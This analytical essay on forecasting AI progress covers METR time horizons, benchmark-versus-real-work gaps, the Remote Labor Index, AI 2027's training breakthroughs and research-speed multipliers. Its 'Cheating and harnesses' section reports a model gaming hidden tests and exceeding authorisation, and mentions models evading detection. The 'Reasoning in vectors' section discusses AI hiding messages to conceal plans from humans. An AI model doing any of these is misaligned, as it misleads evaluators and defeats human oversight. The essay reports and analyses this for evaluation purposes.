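The table is weak evidence that the gap is widening, because the fifth row does not fit the pattern of the first four and GPT-5 wrote noticeably worse code than the Anthropic models of its time. Most SWE-bench problems are also too similar in length to give a good estimate of a time horizon. METR's 95% interval for the difference between the two doubling times runs from −158 months to 2 months, which is too wide to show whether the gap is growing. The percentages are slightly more informative. Maintainers' approval rose 9.6 percentage points a year more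 slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that had set a record on release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

### How reliable is reliable enough?

A headline such as "AI can do five-hour tasks" usually refers to the 50% horizon. Claude Opus 4.5's was 4 hours 49 minutes when METR first measured it, but its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as that of older models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The 50% horizon was therefore nearly eleven times the 80% horizon, about twice the usual ratio. If METR's S-shaped curve held at higher success rates, the model's 90% horizon would be about 7 minutes and its 99% horizon about 7 seconds. The 99% figure is hard to believe, because a few faulty short tasks could lower it a lot, and METR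 later found that its curves had been slightly too shallow, which exaggerates the differences between horizons.

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering) explains that a model's success at its 50% horizon varies mostly between tasks, so it succeeds at some nearly every time and fails at others nearly every time. Running the model again therefore helps less than it would if every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success. A company that can tell the two kinds of task apart, or can check results easily, could still get a lot of work out of a model with a 50% success rate. A company that needs every result to be right would care more about the horizon at a much higher success rate.

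The choice of threshold affects the level of the trend more than its shape. In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, Fox points out that the 80% horizon has also grown exponentially, although the faster growth since 2024 is less clear at that threshold. The trend extension behind *AI 2027* already uses the 80% horizon, so the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is no reason to push the forecast's dates back further.

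### Cheating and harnesses

Some models pass tests without solving the task as intended. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did this more often than any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. On one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

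METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gives GPT-5.6 Sol a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40). Excluding the runs with cheating raises the estimate to 71 hours, but the interval widens to between 13 and 11,400 hours because several of the most informative long tasks then have no data. If cheating counts as success, the estimate exceeds 270 hours. At one doubling every four months, going from 11.3 to 270 hours would take about a year and a half.

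None of the three figures is a good measure of what the model can do. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may understate the model's ability, since it might have been able to solve the task properly, while counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. METR does not consider any of the figures robust, and it concluded from other benchmark results that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of its competitors.

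Cheating may become less common but remain hard to measure. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test of whether models go beyond what they are authorised to do when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases when OpenAI switched off its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. The result is encouraging, but it comes from OpenAI's own test, and METR had warned in its report on GPT-5.6 Sol that a sharp fall in visible misbehaviour could also mean that a model has learned to avoid detection.

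Scores also depend on the harness, the software that runs a model, gives it tools and manages what it can remember. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to discover. On the day GPT-6 Astra came out, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported that the model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's context. OpenAI announced that the model had saturated the benchmark. The foundation uses the standard-harness score to compare models from different companies, since they all run in that harness. The higher score may be more relevant to someone who wants to know what a company could do with its own model. A trend that mixes the two kinds of score would show a jump in ability where only the harness had changed.

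### Whole freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index comes closer to paid work than most benchmarks do. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and the data company Scale AI built it from 240 projects that freelancers had completed for clients, including 3D models, floor plans, videos, music and data analysis. The projects took the freelancers 29 hours on average. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's, and the AI succeeds if its version is at least as good.

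When the index appeared in October 2025, the best AI system succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 held the record at 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the latest ranking, of 10 November 2026, with 41.3%, according to *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026) from the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen. Claude Opus 5.5 is second with 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra third with 20.8%.

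The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% is about four doublings, or roughly one every three months. That pace cannot last much longer, because two more doublings would exceed 100%. Part of the gain comes from better harnesses. For the July results, the Center for AI Safety gave the models professional design software and up to 24 hours per project, and added a second AI agent that criticised drafts until the work improved. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that AI is improving only at tests that are scored automatically.

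Human judges still matter because an AI judge can overstate how much work AI systems can do. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until it agreed with people about the overall success rate of four earlier systems, which was 3.3%. It then scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9% and Claude Opus 4.8 at 18.8%, while human judges scored them at 6.3% and 8.3%. For one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was malformed. A judge could notice this only by opening the 3D file in the right program, which AI agents still do badly. The AI judge ranked the models almost correctly, so its scores would have been a fair guide to which models were better, though not to how much work they could do.

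Time horizons do not describe performance on this index, because success does not fall as projects get longer. Current models can finish in minutes some programming or digital art that would take a person hours, but they cannot transcribe music that a professional could write down quickly. A forecaster therefore cannot use METR's trend for software to predict when AI will be able to do a month of remote work in general.

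Even a very high score would leave some of a freelancer's job untested, because the index contains no conversations with clients and no projects that run for months. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, argue that the index's projects are too well defined and self-contained for high scores to mean that AI can do an entire occupation.

Other research suggests that progress extends well beyond tasks made for benchmarks. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 judgements from experienced workers on over 6,000 tasks from a US government list of occupations. They found mostly broad and continuous gains, with little sign of sudden leaps on narrow groups of tasks. But they chose text tasks that language models could attempt, so their results do not cover the physical or social parts of those jobs.

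### Tasks that AI can check for itself

Benchmarks can also understate ability, sometimes by a large factor. The Redwood Research essay estimated that, as of March 2026, publicly available models had a 50% horizon of between a month and several years on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas. That is around twenty times METR's horizon, and the essay considered a factor well above a hundred plausible. The earlier expectation was a factor of only about four. The 90% horizon is much shorter, even on these tasks.

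If the goal is to build a program that behaves exactly like an existing one, an AI can write a large set of tests, compare the two programs and correct each difference it finds. It may make many bad decisions, but the tests expose them, so a mistake that would ruin a task with a single attempt takes only some time and computing power to fix. AI companies can also train models on such tasks more easily, since a computer can check whether the result is right.

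To test this, the author set AI agents to work on two software projects that would take a person between 3 and 30 years. With an hour or two of human preparation and occasional reminders, the agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. One of the resulting programs was competitive in some respects with a large commercial product, though it had bugs, missing features and poor code. On a hard problem in AI research, similar agents made only between a few days' and a little over a week's worth of progress. They were bad at finding ideas and deciding which deserved more effort.

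These are one researcher's estimates, and they rest partly on private trials that outsiders cannot check. But they led the researcher to almost double the probability they gave to fully automated AI research by the end of 2028, from about 15% to a little under 30%.

Most AI research is harder to check. Redwood Research counts building internal tools and writing faster versions of a precisely described experiment as easy to check. But a researcher testing whether a new training method works at full scale may have to run a large experiment and then interpret an ambiguous result. The author thinks that horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies are two or three times shorter than on METR's suite, and that this gap does not seem to be growing rapidly. If both estimates are right, a model's horizon on easily checked software is 40 to 60 times its horizon on randomly chosen tasks inside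 an AI company.

### What a gap does to a forecast

If measured horizons are too long by a constant factor *g*, and horizons double every *d* months, the delay is:

delay = log₂(g) × d

A tenfold gap takes about 3.3 doublings (log₂ 10) to close. At four months per doubling, that is about 13 months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, and at that rate the gap would close in under 10 months.

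| Size of the gap | Where it comes from | Doublings | Delay at four months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 3 times | Redwood Research: METR's suite compared with tasks inside AI companies | 1 to 1.6 | 4 to 6 months |
| 7 times | METR: tests compared with maintainers' decisions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.8 | 11 months |
| 10 times | Illustration | 3.3 | 13 months |
| 40 to 60 times | Redwood Research: easily checked software compared with tasks inside AI companies | 5.3 to 5.9 | 21 to 24 months |
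| 100 times | Illustration | 6.6 | 27 months |

These delays overlap, so they should not be added together. Some forecasts already allow for the gap between benchmarks and real work. Lifland's forecast raises the required horizon from six months on real work to ten years on METR's scale. This twentyfold allowance adds about 17 months if the horizon doubles every four months. It is larger than the gap METR found between tests and maintainers, so someone who accepts Lifland's requirement has little reason to subtract that gap again. If each doubling takes less time than the last, a constant gap causes even less delay. On the accelerating curve in *AI 2027*, a tenfold gap delays meeting Jurkovic's requirement of 1.5 working months by less than five months.

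A growing gap is much more serious. Suppose test horizons and useful horizons both start at 15 minutes, and test horizons double every four months. If useful horizons grow by only half a doubling in that time, they double every eight months. The table shows how long it would take to reach Jurkovic's and Lifland's requirements under different assumptions.

| Assumption | Months until 1.5 working months | Months until 10 working years |
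|---|---|---|
| No gap | 40 | 65 |
| Constant tenfold gap | 53 | 78 |
| Useful horizon grows three-quarters as fast | 53 | 87 |
| Useful horizon grows half as fast | 80 | 130 |

A horizon of 1.5 working months arrives on the same date whether the gap is a constant factor of ten or growth runs at three-quarters of the pace, because slower growth has also widened the gap to a factor of ten by then. The two dates differ for longer horizons. Growth at half the pace delays a ten-year horizon by more than five years.

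For self-contained programming, the evidence fits a roughly constant gap between benchmark scores and practical ability better than one that grows quickly. METR has clearly shown that automatic tests overstate how much AI-written code people would accept, but has found only weak signs that this gap is growing. Redwood Research's estimate for tasks inside AI companies suggests the same, and the rapid rise in Remote Labor Index scores makes it unlikely that AI performance on messier work is generally falling far behind. However, METR's comparison of test results with maintainers' judgments covers small changes to existing programs, and nobody has made a similar comparison for projects that take months.

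The gap is most likely to widen where work depends on judgement. A Redwood Research author thinks that AI's judgement is improving much more slowly than its ability to carry out long tasks. This may be because judgement depends mostly on pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, which may be progressing two to three times more slowly than AI overall. Research taste could therefore realistically grow at half the pace. This would delay a superhuman coder somewhat, since large software projects also need good judgement. It would delay a superhuman AI researcher far more, because choosing experiments is central to that job.

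## New training methods and breaks in the trend

If research taste improves only half as fast as the ability to carry out long coding tasks, something has to change before AI can do a researcher's whole job. Forecasters who expect a jump usually point to new training methods. In *AI 2027*, thousands of copies of Agent-2 help OpenBrain make two breakthroughs in March 2027, and the company builds both into Agent-3, its first superhuman coder. One lets the model reason in vectors (long lists of numbers) as well as in words. The other uses slow, compute-heavy thinking as training material for the next model.

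### Reasoning in vectors

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes each one in a series of layers. While working on a later token, it can look up its intermediate results for earlier ones, but results from a late layer can reach an early layer only through the text the model has written. If a chain of reasoning has more steps than the model has layers, the model must therefore write some of its intermediate results down.

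A token carries much less information than the vectors that pass between a model's layers. If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token holds log₂(100,000), or about 16.6 bits. A vector of 4,000 numbers at 16 bits each holds 64,000 bits, nearly 4,000 times as much. *AI 2027* describes a new method, "neuralese recurrence", that feeds these vectors back into the early layers, so the model doesn't have to put each thought into words. Agent-3's long-term memory also consists of vectors, whereas older systems kept written notes.

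Researchers at Meta published a version of this idea in 2024. AI 2027 said in 2025 that no leading company was known to use it in its best models, probably because it made training too inefficient for a small gain. When a model learns from ordinary text, it can practise predicting every word of a sentence at once, because the earlier words are already there. With neuralese, each prediction needs a vector that the model has yet to compute, so it has to go through the sentence one word at a time. AI 2027 forecasts that by April 2027 research will have made this training more efficient and increased the gain. It doesn't explain why that should happen by then, or estimate how much more capable the model would become.

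If neuralese never arrives, the authors write, models might think in an efficient artificial language or learn to hide messages in harmless-looking English. Hidden messages would not make a model better at research, but they would make it harder for humans to see what the model is planning, and the later plot depends on that. This fallback suggests that neuralese matters more to the story as a way to conceal plans than as a way to improve research. The authors say their story becomes considerably more optimistic if AI still reasons in mostly honest English when it automates research.

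### Amplifying and distilling

The other breakthrough, iterated distillation and amplification, repeats two steps. To amplify a model, a company uses far more computing power than usual on each problem. It may let the model think longer, use tools or make many attempts, and it keeps only the best results. To distil these results, the company trains a new model to reach them quickly and with less computing power. It then amplifies the new model.

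Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving a problem, and a reliable checker recognises correct solutions. With 16 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁶, or 97%. A new model can learn from that solution and may then solve similar problems at the first attempt. Without a checker, a company would have to pick an attempt at random, which would have only a 20% chance of being correct. Extra attempts also don't help with problems the model has no chance of solving.

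DeepMind used this approach for its Go program AlphaGo. Searching through possible moves let the program play better than its neural network could alone, and the network then learned from the results. AlphaGo eventually played better than any human. The rules of Go determine who has won, and early versions of the method have likewise worked for years on mathematics and coding problems with clear answers. The scenario assumes that by early 2027 models can also judge less clear-cut work well enough to learn from it. OpenBrain later relies on this to teach research taste, giving copies of Agent-3 open research challenges and scoring each copy by how impressive its progress is.

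The AI judge for the Remote Labor Index was too generous, and a model trained on its verdicts might have learned to make attractive pictures of malformed 3D objects. The judge could rank whole models, but training needs one that can rank separate attempts at the same task. The mechanism in the scenario already works for code with good tests, but for research taste it depends on a judge that nobody has publicly demonstrated.

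The scenario's dates come from extending METR's trend, and the calculation includes neither breakthrough. The two methods only illustrate what might keep that trend going. Someone who doubts that neuralese will work therefore has little reason to expect a later date. Because the trend was measured over several years, it already includes the breakthroughs of those years, so neuralese would justify an earlier date only if it were a bigger advance than usual.

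### Unhobbling

Leopold Aschenbrenner gives new methods a larger role. In *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he expects effective compute to grow about 100,000-fold between GPT-4 and the end of 2027. He expects further gains from "unhobbling", or removing obvious handicaps that keep a model from using abilities it already has. For example, a model that has to answer a hard mathematics problem immediately will do badly, even if it could solve the problem step by step.

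| Change | Gain that Aschenbrenner reports |
|---|---|
| Training on human ratings of answers | People liked a small model as much as an untreated model over 100 times larger |
| Writing out the reasoning step by step | Equivalent to more than 10 times the effective compute on mathematics and reasoning |
| Software that organises the model's work | From about 2% to between 14% and 23% on SWE-bench with GPT-4 |
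| Better training after GPT-4's release, tools and supporting software | From 20% to nearly 40% on METR's agent tasks |

Aschenbrenner cites a survey by Epoch AI, which found that unhobbling techniques typically improve results on many benchmarks by as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in effective compute would. He calls unhobbling the hardest part of progress to quantify and leaves it out of his chart of effective compute.

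Aschenbrenner's most specific prediction was about how long models could think. He estimated that a model in 2024 could make good use of a few hundred tokens of reasoning, roughly what a person thinks in a few minutes. A model that could use millions of tokens could think for the equivalent of several months. A 2021 experiment with the board game Hex found that about 16 times more computing power during play could replace 10 times more during training. If language models behaved similarly, 10,000 times more thinking would be worth about 1,000 times more training compute, which Aschenbrenner compares to the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. He suggested that a little reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, might be enough to teach models to plan and correct their mistakes.

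OpenAI released o1, the first of its reasoning models, later that year. Aschenbrenner had named a mechanism in advance and it worked, which is a better record than most forecasts of breakthroughs have. The general idea of unhobbling is much less useful for forecasting. Almost any later advance could count as removing some handicap, so we can't use the idea to predict how much ability will rise or when. One handicap on his list is the lack of long-term memory, which *AI 2027* also removes, using vectors.

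Aschenbrenner's forecast also depended on new methods to keep the existing trend going. Companies were running out of internet text, and research suggested that a model gains almost nothing more from the same data after about 16 passes. He thought companies would probably solve this, perhaps with something like AlphaGo's self-play, but he saw a real chance that progress would stall. A breakthrough may therefore cause no visible jump if the trend would have flattened without it.

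### Jumps in other technologies

The history of technology gives some idea of how often trends break. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) describes how AI Impacts investigated 37 technological trends. The group measured each jump by how many years the same progress would have taken on the previous trend. Ten events were clearly jumps of more than 100 years, and another five were jumps of 10 to 100 years. A further 48 were jumps of at least ten years, but the earlier trends were too unclear for those results to mean much.

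Nuclear weapons are the most famous of the ten. Weight for weight, explosives had improved over about a thousand years from half as powerful as TNT to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. They used a newly discovered physical process, the American government spent enormous sums on them, and a chain reaction works only above a critical mass.

The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about four times faster than the fastest passenger liners, even though aircraft had been improving gradually. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 flew at up to 30 miles an hour, a speed that liners reached only around 1909. If it had been able to cross the ocean, it would have been about six years ahead of the ships' trend. But no aeroplane could fly the necessary 1,600 miles until much later, and by then aeroplanes were far faster than ships.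 The speed record for crossing the Atlantic therefore rose in a single jump that reflected sixteen years of steady improvement in aircraft.

Grace notes that an observer could have predicted the similar jump that came with intercontinental missiles in 1957. A missile has to fly extremely fast to cross an ocean. Anyone who saw that rockets were gaining speed faster than aeroplanes could have inferred that the speed record would jump as soon as rockets had intercontinental range.

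The size of a jump also depends on the assumed trend. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of its time, assuming linear or exponential growth in ship size. But warships had been growing along a curve that would have reached infinity in the late 1860s, and by that curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. Growth did not continue along the curve, and nobody built a larger ship for about forty years. This is a reason to be cautious about similar curves, like the one in *AI 2027*.

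These cases show that sudden breaks happen, and that people who measure the right thing can see some of them coming. The counts don't give the probability of a jump in AI, though. AI Impacts (2015) explains that it did not pick its trends at random, so ten large jumps in 37 trends may well be more than a random sample would contain.

### Emergent abilities and the choice of metric

Researchers have had a similar argument about language models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) describes abilities that were absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. On some arithmetic problems, models scored near zero over a wide range of sizes, then improved sharply at larger sizes. A forecaster who had looked only at the small models would not have predicted the improvement.

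Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the choice of metric often creates the jump. An arithmetic answer usually counts as correct only if every digit is right. When the researchers counted the wrong digits instead, the improvement was much smoother.

If a model completes each step of a ten-step task with probability *p*, and a single mistake ruins the result, it completes the whole task with probability *p*¹⁰. Raising its accuracy per step from 80% to 95% therefore raises its success rate on the task from 11% to 60%.

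| Accuracy per step | Success on a ten-step task | Number of steps with 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 3 |
| 90% | 35% | 7 |
| 95% | 60% | 14 |
| 99% | 90% | 69 |

The last column grows much like METR's time horizon. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task a model can complete half the time, so a steady fall in errors produces exponential growth. The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that the model never corrects them. If a model with 80% accuracy on each step learned to notice and fix half of its mistakes, its accuracy would in effect rise to 90%, and its success rate on ten-step tasks would rise from 11% to 35%. This is one way reasoning models could improve a lot on long tasks without gaining new knowledge.

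A jump that comes from a harsh metric can still matter, because people often care about the result it measures. Suppose a task takes an employee four hours, and checking an AI's attempt takes one hour. If the attempt fails, the employee does the task from scratch. Using the AI then takes 4.6 hours on average if it succeeds 11% of the time, which is longer than doing the task without it, and 2.6 hours if it succeeds 60% of the time. The break-even point is a 25% success rate. Even if accuracy per step rose gradually over two years, the company would go from having no use for the AI to using it for every task of this kind once the success rate passed 25%.

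The reply to Wei and colleagues is therefore more relevant to whether sudden jumps can be predicted than to how much they matter. It implies that someone who tracks accuracy per step can see the change coming, as an engineer in the 1950s could have with missiles. That works only if the steps are known and measurable, and nobody has a good measure of the steps involved in research taste.

### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

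Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) looks for breaks in the trends of four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure, including a straight line, a line with a bend, several accelerating curves, and separate lines for reasoning models and other models.

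A flexible curve almost always fits past data better than a straight line, so a good fit proves little. Epoch AI therefore fitted each curve only to results up to a certain date and measured its errors in predicting later ones. It then added one more result and repeated the test. Its main comparison used errors over the six months after each cutoff.

On three of the four metrics, the test gave strong evidence that progress had sped up, and the two separate lines gave the best predictions across these three. Reasoning models started with a one-time jump above the older trend, then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several accelerating curves predicted individual metrics almost as well, so the exact growth rate remains uncertain.

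WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, and companies have not focused on those conditions in training. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which may be too little to detect a break. The other three metrics consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much.

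The arrival of reasoning models is a plausible cause, but the test can't isolate it. During the same few months, companies began to use more reinforcement learning, let models use more computing power on each answer, and trained them to write out their reasoning. Nobody could have drawn a separate line for reasoning models in 2023, before they existed, and the test can't show whether another such change is coming.

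If reinforcement learning caused the faster trend, the trend may not last. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once this kind of training takes up a sizable share of computing power. A company that uses 1% of its computing power for reinforcement learning can increase that amount tenfold with little effect on its other work. Once the share reaches half, even doubling it would take all the computing power left for other uses, so further growth depends on buying more chips.

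### Claude Mythos Preview

The next apparent break came in spring 2026. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview two months after Claude Opus 4.6, and people soon disagreed about whether it was ahead of the trend. Benjamin Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the model represented about six months of progress in two on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Outside estimates, however, put it on trend on Epoch AI's index. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* asks whether Mythos might have started a faster trend.

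Both results could be correct, because Mythos may have been a large step for Anthropic but an ordinary one for the industry. A reader of Todd's essay pointed out that both results come from the same scores. Anthropic's chart compares Mythos with the company's earlier models, while the outside estimate converts Mythos's score to Epoch AI's scale and compares it with models from OpenAI and Google as well as Anthropic's. Todd notes that Anthropic had been behind on that scale.

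Other comparisons also suggest a small lead. *How good is Mythos?* puts the model a month or two ahead of the trend on average across many good benchmarks. Its lead was largest on SWE-bench Pro, at about three months, but it may have memorised some of the answers. On tests of hacking ability, which Mythos became famous for, it was essentially tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* records that sceptics emphasised this tie because the launch of GPT-5.5 had not led to a catastrophe. The tie is a fair reason to doubt that Mythos was unique, but not to doubt that both models were much better at hacking than their predecessors.

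In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that much of the recent improvement probably came from tools such as code interpreters and automatic checks. He sees this as evidence against the idea that larger language models can keep improving indefinitely. He may be right about the cause, but he is describing something very close to Aschenbrenner's unhobbling. A company that wants software written will hardly care whether the gain came from the model or its tools, but the cause matters for the forecast because a trend that depends on adding tools will slow once the useful ones are in place.

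Todd considered four explanations. First, Mythos might have been a fluke or a case of catching up. Second, Anthropic might have increased training compute by more than it could repeat. Mythos's price, about five times that of its predecessor, suggested a much larger model. Third, AI might have begun to learn general skills for long tasks. Fourth, it might have begun to speed up Anthropic's research substantially. Only the last two would be reasons to expect further acceleration. Todd found the first two more plausible, partly because the evidence for a large research speed-up was weak at the time.

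Later results make it less likely that a single step is the whole explanation. METR found a faster trend on Anthropic's index, drawing on unreleased models that the company trained after Mythos. The Indian Express reports that METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason for the acceleration. But the index consists of tasks that are easy to check, and growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Either would make the acceleration look larger than it is.

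Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites OpenAI's data on its own research work as evidence against a general acceleration. The length of real research tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend would predict. The data come from a different company and cover only a few months, so they don't refute METR's finding. The two results could both be true if the new training methods have mainly sped up progress on work that a computer can check.

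## How automated coding is turned into a research speed-up

A company with a superhuman coder must still wait for experiments to run, interpret the results and decide what to try next. In *AI 2027*, superintelligence nevertheless arrives nine months after the superhuman coder. To estimate the pace, Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed how many years the company's human researchers would need to get from each milestone to the next without AI help or extra chips, and how many times faster the work would go with AI. They divided the first number by the second to get the calendar time.

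The second number is the AI R&D progress multiplier. At a multiplier of 5, a company improves its software as much in one week as it would in five weeks without any AI built after 2024. In the AXRP interview, Lifland explained that the human-only years can be divided by the multiplier because both numbers refer to the same stage of research. Discoveries get harder as the field advances, but the estimate of human-only years already includes that difficulty.

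### From human years to months

| Milestone | Multiplier | Source of the multiplier | Human-only years to the next milestone (80% interval) | Source of the years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder (SC) | 5 | A list of savings from fast coding | 4 (1.5 to 10), with a 15% chance of zero | Guesses for several cases |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | 25 | Small surveys, adjusted by judgement | 19 (2.3 to 380) | A formula and a guess about an earlier step |
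| Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) | 250 | A survey about human researchers, extended beyond the human range | 95 (2.4 to 1,000,000) | The same formula and a guess about the size of the step |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | 2,000 | The previous step, lowered by judgement | | |

The multiplier rises within each gap because the AI keeps improving. Kokotajlo and Lifland interpolate exponentially, so equal amounts of progress multiply it by equal factors. Halfway from 5 to 25, for example, it is about 11. If humans would need *H* years and the multiplier rises from *a* to *b*, the calendar time is:

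time = H × (1/a − 1/b) / ln(b/a)

For the first gap, that is 4 × (0.2 − 0.04) / 1.61, or 0.40 years. A constant multiplier of 5 would give 0.8 years.

| Gap | Human-only years | Multiplier | Calculated time | Published median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC to SAR | 4 | 5 to 25 | 0.40 years | 0.3 years |
| SAR to SIAR | 19 | 25 to 250 | 0.30 years | 0.3 years |
| SIAR to ASI | 95 | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years | 0.16 years |

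The first row differs because the simulation includes a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher. This lowers the median from 4 human-only years of work to about 3.4, which takes 0.34 calendar years to complete.

The published medians add up to about nine months, but the median date for ASI in the same forecast is 13 months after the superhuman coder. Long tails of slow outcomes again push the median of the total above the sum of the medians. Lifland gave a similar example from his newer forecasts, in which his median dates for automated coding and for AI that matches top experts at everything are three years apart, but his median for the time between them is 1.25 years.

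Most of the speed comes from the growth of the multiplier. The three gaps add up to 118 human-only years, which would take almost 24 years at a constant multiplier of 5. The simulation varied the human-only years but used a single value for each multiplier, which Kokotajlo and Lifland list as a limitation. If every multiplier were half as large, the calculated total would double from about 10 months to about 21.

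FutureSearch's professional forecasters seem to have expected much smaller speed-ups. Three of them estimated that getting from SAR to SIAR would take 11.5 human-only years, fewer than the authors' 19, but one calendar year instead of 0.3. Dividing these medians suggests an average speed-up of around 12, compared with more than 60 in the authors' forecast.

### What a superhuman coder saves

Kokotajlo and Lifland divide AI research into choosing experiments and carrying them out. A superhuman coder does the second part. Given its speed and the number of copies, they assume that coding becomes about a hundred times faster, while the supply of chips for running experiments stays the same. To work out how much this speeds up research, they list ways in which faster coding could get more out of those chips.

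| Effect | Guess | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible priorities | 1.5 to 3 times | The most important team can use most of the chips without leaving them idle while it writes code |
| Smaller experiments | 1.2 to 2 times | Teams put more engineering into research that needs less computing power |
| Less waste | 1.2 to 2 times | AI finds bugs before a run starts and stops failed runs early |
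| Better experiments | 1.1 to 1.5 times | One run tests more variables or rules out more alternative explanations |
| Less diversity | 0.8 to 1 times | Copies of one AI have the same blind spots |

The first effect is the largest. Suppose a company gives its best team a fifth of its chips. Today, giving that team all of them might make it only 1.5 times as fast, because the chips would sit idle while people wrote the code for the next experiment. If that code were ready almost immediately, the team could work nearly five times as fast.

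Multiplying the ranges gives a speed-up of 5.8, with a 90% interval from 3.4 to 10. The authors settled on 5. They left out any help the coder might give with choosing experiments, which would raise the figure, but the same method gave an implausibly high result for the superhuman researcher.

These mechanisms are sensible, and an engineer could check some of them by measuring how often chips stand idle or how many runs fail because of bugs. But the sizes of the effects are guesses. The total would be 1.9 if every effect were at the low end of its range and 18 if all were at the high end. The savings may also overlap, since a company that wastes fewer runs has less to gain from making each run smaller.

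Another survey the authors cite suggests that multiplying estimates of separate effects overstates the total. Five current or former employees of leading AI companies estimated how many times faster AI progress would go with thirty AI copies of each employee working at thirty times human speed. Their direct estimates averaged about 5, but multiplying their estimates of the separate effects gave an average of 14. If the effects listed for the superhuman coder are overstated by the same factor, its true multiplier would be about 2.

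### Amdahl's law

Critics often object to large multipliers by citing Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a fraction *p* of the work goes *s* times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole job speeds up by:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If coding is half the work and becomes a hundred times faster, the job takes 0.505 of the original time, a speed-up of 1.98. Even infinitely fast coding would only double the pace. A fivefold speed-up would require about 81% of the work to go a hundred times faster. A 25-fold speed-up is impossible if more than 4% of the work still takes as long as before.

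METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses Amdahl's law as a deliberately cautious assumption. It estimates that AI could automate between a quarter and half of AI research tasks in January 2026, which corresponds to a speed-up of 1.33 to 2 times. The model never reaches complete automation, but it predicts 99% automation by about 2032. Very large speed-ups are therefore possible under Amdahl's law, but only if AI automates nearly all of the work, including the parts it currently does worst.

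Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that the law treats research as a fixed list of tasks. If an AI chose much better experiments but did nothing to speed up carrying them out, which is half of the work, progress could still more than double because researchers would learn more from each experiment. This is a good answer for an AI with superhuman research taste, but a much weaker one for the superhuman coder, because humans still choose most of the experiments at that stage. The fivefold figure depends instead on the claim that a company can use extra code to save computing power and researchers' time.

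### Labour uplift and the progress multiplier

Labour uplift is how many times more productive AI makes a researcher. The progress multiplier is how much faster the software improves. The multiplier is usually smaller because research also needs computing power for experiments. The gap between them depends on how well extra code can make up for limited computing power.

Kwa (2026), in a note for METR, shows how to convert faster coding into a research speed-up. Anthropic had reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. If coding was half of a researcher's work, a standard economic formula gives a labour uplift of 8^0.5, or 2.83. Kwa then uses a rough estimate by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that, when computing power stays the same, research speeds up by the labour uplift to the power of 0.55. This gives a research speed-up of 1.77 times.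 Doubling the pace of research would take a labour uplift of about 3.5. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

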